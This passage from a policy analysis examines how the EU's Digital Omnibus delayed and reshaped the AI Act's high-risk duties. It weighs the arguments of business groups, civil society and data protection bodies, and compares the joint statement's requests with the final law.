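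Critics also asked who had caused the delay. ANEC blamed inefficient management and "obfuscation" in the drafting work as well as technical complexity. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, told Hacker and colleagues that it was "hypocritical" of economic actors to cause delays and then use them to reopen the debate. That criticism hardly applies to small firms, since so few of them took part. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the drafting process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

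Moving a deadline also creates uncertainty. Roccia wrote in *A view from Brussels* in early 2026 that everyone had been working towards a clear August date, but that the proposed change left them with "no legal certainty". Companies might not learn until May whether the August duties would apply. The Commission had proposed to start the duties a set time after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or by a final date at the latest. The alliance's formula of six months after the tools were ready had the same weakness, because nobody could know the date in advance. A fixed date avoids this problem but may again arrive before the standards are ready.

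Companies that prepared early lose part of their advantage because competitors can now put off the same expense. According to Kilian and colleagues, some growing start-ups had been aligning with the expected standards since mid-2023. The early work keeps some value because the duties will still apply later, and legal technology companies also hoped that compliance would win clients' trust.

The needs of small firms do not obviously justify a delay for large ones. In his article, Toffaletti asked for later enforcement only for SMEs, but the alliance asked in its letter for a general delay with "particular consideration" for SMEs. The joint statement did not distinguish between firms by size. A general delay gives the same extra time to companies that could afford the lawyers. But a delay for SMEs alone would leave some job applicants less protected than others, because a faulty hiring tool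 does the same harm whether its maker is large or small.

The Commission could also have written common specifications, which the Act provides as a fallback when standards are missing. Kilian and colleagues explain that it could do so only after the standards bodies had missed their deadline, and not if a harmonised standard was about to appear. If the Commission could have written them in time, these specifications would have given small providers the missing instructions without a general delay.

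The high-risk duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027. That leaves more than 13 months to apply the quality management standard, slightly longer than the 12 months that most of Kilian and colleagues' interviewees thought one standard required. The risk management standard would have had to be ready by 2 December 2026 to leave 12 months as well, three weeks after the German consultation on its draft closed. The alliance could still get the six months it requested if the remaining standards and guidance are ready by early June 2027.

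## What did the Digital Omnibus change, and why did civil society object?

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed that the duties for Annex III systems start by 2 December 2027 at the latest, though they could start sooner if standards or other help for companies were ready. Parliament and the Council replaced that plan with fixed dates, reversed several proposed cuts and removed machinery from the AI Act's direct scope. Civil society groups had opposed any delay, and the EU's data protection bodies objected to parts of the proposal.

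### A start date that depended on the Commission

Under the Commission's proposal, the high-risk duties would apply to Annex III systems six months after the Commission formally decided that enough support for compliance was available, and to Annex I systems after 12 months. If no decision came in time, the duties would start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

If the Commission had made its decision on 1 March 2027, the duties would have applied from 1 September 2027 to a maker of hiring software (an Annex III use) and from 1 March 2028 to a maker of AI safety components for lifts (an Annex I product). Without a decision, they would have applied to the hiring software maker from the fallback date of 2 December 2027. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed that date, because the six-month period would have ended after it.

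The mechanism offered small providers less than it seemed to. The support could include harmonised standards, common specifications or Commission guidelines, but the proposal did not require standards. The Commission could therefore have started the countdown before the standards a provider was waiting for were available. Six months is also half the time that most of the companies Kilian and colleagues interviewed thought they needed to apply one standard.

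### Literacy, registration and relief by size

The change to the AI literacy duty had the widest reach, because the duty covers every company that uses AI, even a hotel that only buys software. The Commission wanted to remove the duty; it and the member states would "encourage" training instead. It argued that a uniform duty did not suit every company and especially burdened smaller ones. According to Niestadt, the Commission expected this change to save businesses €222.75 million a year, over half of the proposal's maximum savings of €429.5 million. It estimated that delaying the high-risk rules would save €68 million to €204 million. For most of the chambers' members, which use AI rather than build it, the literacy change was probably worth more than the delay.

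The Commission also wanted to end the duty to register Annex III systems in a public EU database when their providers consider them exempt from the high-risk rules. Providers would only have had to keep their written assessment and show it to authorities on request.

Two official bodies opposed this in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), adopted on 20 January. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. Both bodies argued that providers would be tempted to claim the exemption without much thought if outsiders could not see that they had done so. They also cited the Commission's own estimate that removing the public record would save at most 1,485 companies €100 each, or only €148,500 a year in total.

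Small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 staff, would get some of the relief that SMEs already had. They could submit simplified technical documentation on a Commission form and would face the lower ceiling on fines. For the company with 300 staff and a turnover of €60 million, the maximum fine for neglecting its high-risk duties would fall from €15 million to €1.8 million.

SMEs would gain most from a change to the requirement for quality management systems. The Act let only microenterprises, the smallest SMEs, meet parts of that requirement in a simplified way, and the Commission wanted to extend the option to all SMEs. The €319,000 cost in the joint statement that Eurochambres signed appears to be entirely for a new quality management system, so this change addressed that cost more directly than a delay could.

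The EDPB and EDPS were uneasy about relief based on headcount. AI software scales easily, so a company's size may be a poor guide to the harm its product can do. A ten-person company can sell a faulty hiring tool to hundreds of employers. The objection is stronger against lighter safety requirements than against shorter forms or smaller fines, which leave the requirements in place.

### Who objected

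Civil society opposition began before there was a proposal. On 4 July 2025, a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that "there is no stop the clock", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. Five days later, 43 organisations and nine individuals, mostly academics, wrote to three commissioners to oppose any delay or reopening of the Act. ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* (2025) lists the drafters as the consumer organisation BEUC, the digital rights network EDRi, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe and ECNL itself, which works on civic freedoms. On 23 September, 31 NGOs repeated the appeal, according to Agence Europe's *NGOs and civil society urge European Commission not to postpone implementation*.

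After the proposal came out, BEUC objected that it went far beyond "targeted modification". The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl called it "an unprecedented attack on digital rights", in a passage Niestadt quotes. In spring 2026, just before the final negotiations, 40 groups asked legislators in Amnesty International's *Open Letter* to reject the omnibus altogether.

These critics argued that people would go unprotected for longer, that the evidence for a delay was weak, and that reopening the law would invite deeper cuts. The claims need separate answers, since someone can accept that the standards were late and still object to dropping the registration requirement.

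### Longer without protection

The delay postpones safeguards for people assessed by AI systems. Under the original timetable, a company selling software in early 2027 that ranks job applicants would have had to check the quality of its data and build in human oversight. It now has until December 2027 to do so.

For some products the loss could last much longer. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties start, unless their design changes significantly. The Commission proposed to move that cut-off along with the start date, and to extend the exemption to every unit of a model once the provider had lawfully sold one. A company that sold the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 could then have kept selling the same version without meeting the high-risk requirements. The EDPB and EDPS warned that this would leave more systems outside the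 Act's requirements. Frequent updates might end the exemption for much software, but only if they changed the design significantly.

The Commission replied that the proposal would not alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because it changed neither the range of regulated systems nor the requirements. This addresses the objection that the proposal weakened the rules, but not that it delayed them. The Commission's better argument was that missing standards and authorities threatened the "effective entry into application" of the duties. Rules protect people less when companies do not know how to follow them and no authority is ready to enforce them.

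Business groups mostly considered the delay necessary. CCIA Europe supported it, while two telecommunications associations, Connect Europe and GSMA, wanted the duties to start a full year after the standards were in place. The signatories of a joint statement published by DIGITALEUROPE added that many companies were already subject to "robust sectoral frameworks". That argument is fair for medical devices and machines, which need approval under other laws, but it hardly applies to software that rejects job applicants.

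The data protection bodies took a middle position. They accepted that some reasons for the delay were "at least partially objective", but asked the legislators to consider keeping the original date for certain duties, such as transparency. The Commission had not offered that option for high-risk systems.

### The case for delay

In a July 2025 letter, critics including the 5Rights Foundation said they saw no "credible evidence" that deregulation was necessary or would work. They called for a full impact assessment, in which the Commission normally compares the costs and benefits of different options. They also blamed the late standards mainly on industry, though that criticism hardly applies to small firms.

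The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and saw no policy options it could meaningfully compare. It pointed instead to its consultations, which drew 718 replies in spring 2025 and 513 in the autumn, and to a panel in which 106 SMEs answered questions about the digital package. The 40 groups that wrote in 2026 considered this consultation inadequate.

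The critics had the better case on procedure. Niestadt notes that the Commission's guidelines require an impact assessment whenever it can choose between policy options. Here it could clearly choose between a conditional start and a fixed one, and in March 2026 both the Council and Parliament's lead committees chose the fixed one. An impact assessment could also have compared the savings for companies with the harm to job applicants, borrowers and patients.

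The critics' factual case has weakened since July 2025 because the standards were as late as business groups had predicted. This supports some postponement for providers, but it does not show that 16 months was the right length or that deployers needed as much time as providers.

### What reopening the Act led to

The July letter warned that even "targeted changes" could end up rolling back fundamental rights. Its signatories were thinking of the sustainability omnibus, which they believed had greatly weakened the laws it was meant to simplify.

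The November proposal proved them partly right. Besides the delay, it included the cuts to the literacy and registration requirements. It also widened permission to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias in AI systems. The Act had allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems, and only when strictly necessary. The Commission wanted to allow it for all AI systems and models, and to require only that it be necessary.

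Industry then asked for more exceptions. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) cited a Commission proposal to move medical devices to Section B of Annex I as a reason to move comparable products too. Parliament then proposed changes to Annex I that involved thirteen delegated acts, which are detailed rules the Commission adopts under powers given by a law. The signatories of the letter published by Amnesty International objected that this made the Act more complicated and weakened protection against faulty medical AI.

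The Commission maintained that its amendments were targeted and kept the same level of protection. Industry replied that AI requirements would move into sector-specific laws rather than disappear. Whether that is true depends on what those laws eventually require.

But reopening the Act also gave its defenders a chance to win changes. Both the Council and Parliament refused to end registration and asked only for a shorter entry, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*. Under the final text, companies must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. The text also restores strict necessity as the test for using sensitive data. The legislators added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, which has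 applied since 2 December 2026.

The 40 groups still objected to the negotiating positions. The shorter registration entry left out the countries where a system was on sale and the provider's reason for exempting itself, the details an outsider would most want. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights would also lose some of their power to request documents directly from companies, and would have to go through the market surveillance authorities instead.

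### Fixed dates and an exit for machinery

The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament followed on 26 March. Both wanted fixed dates, so the conditional mechanism had lost its support before their talks began. Negotiators had hoped to finish in late April, but disagreement over the list of products in Annex I delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached a political agreement on 7 May. *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Köver, 2026) reported it as a loosening of duties for industry.

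The European Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the Annex III duties would have started.

The fixed dates are the Commission's fallback dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Companies therefore got the longest delay that the November proposal allowed. The duties will not start earlier even if the standards are ready early, but everyone now knows when they will start. CCIA Europe had asked for these dates, and the data protection bodies had questioned whether a "moveable deadline" would undermine legal certainty. SMEunited and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, the two groups that represent only smaller firms, had wanted the start dates to depend on the standards.

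The legislators agreed that the AI Act's high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to products under the Machinery Regulation, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains. Instead, the Commission is to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery sector's own rules.

Trade unions objected to this change because it is workers who stand next to the machines. Ståhl and Romani demanded in the title of their article that simpler AI rules not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers. The exemption is certain, but the new machinery rules still have to be written. If the Commission meets its deadline of August 2028, they could arrive at about the same time as the duties for other Annex I products. If it is late, as it was with guidance under the original Act, machinery will have only its existing safety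 rules while other products are subject to the AI Act.

Medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft stay under the AI Act. The Commission may remove an AI Act requirement for specified products where their sector's law already gives equivalent protection, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. The legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software that only assists the user, improves performance or adds convenience does not count as having a safety function, even if it runs inside a regulated product. A small company that makes software to reduce a lift's energy use can now argue more easily that its product is not high-risk.

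### The joint statement's requests and the final law

The signatories of the joint statement of March 2026, Eurochambres among them, got much of the delay they wanted but less of the restructuring.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Postpone the Act's upcoming deadlines | Largely granted: 16 months for Annex III and 12 for Annex I, but most transparency duties started on time |
| Do so in a separate, quick law | Not granted: the delay stayed in the omnibus |
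| Move sectors with their own safety laws from Section A to Section B | Granted in substance for machinery only; other products may get exemptions from specific requirements |
| Align the timing of the AI omnibus with that of its sister proposal on data and cybersecurity | Not granted: the legislators finished the AI law separately |
| Clarify how companies may use personal data to develop AI | Granted in part: a wider legal basis for correcting bias, under strict conditions |

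The legislators delayed a transparency requirement for generative AI systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026. Their providers had until 2 December that year to mark output as artificially generated, a deadline two months earlier than the Commission had proposed.

The most important refusal concerns Section A. A medical technology company must still comply with both the AI Act and the medical device rules unless the Commission decides that particular requirements overlap. This is closer to the duplicate paperwork the signatories complained about than to the remedy they proposed.

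Raposo complained that the law changed too little and mostly delayed deadlines, the opposite of the trade unions' complaint. His criticism is more accurate for Annex III systems than for machinery, where the legislators changed which law applies. A small company that sells hiring software may have less paperwork in December 2027 than the original Act required, but it must still show that its tool is accurate and robust enough. Unless the remaining standards are ready by then, the company will again have to decide for itself what "enough" means.
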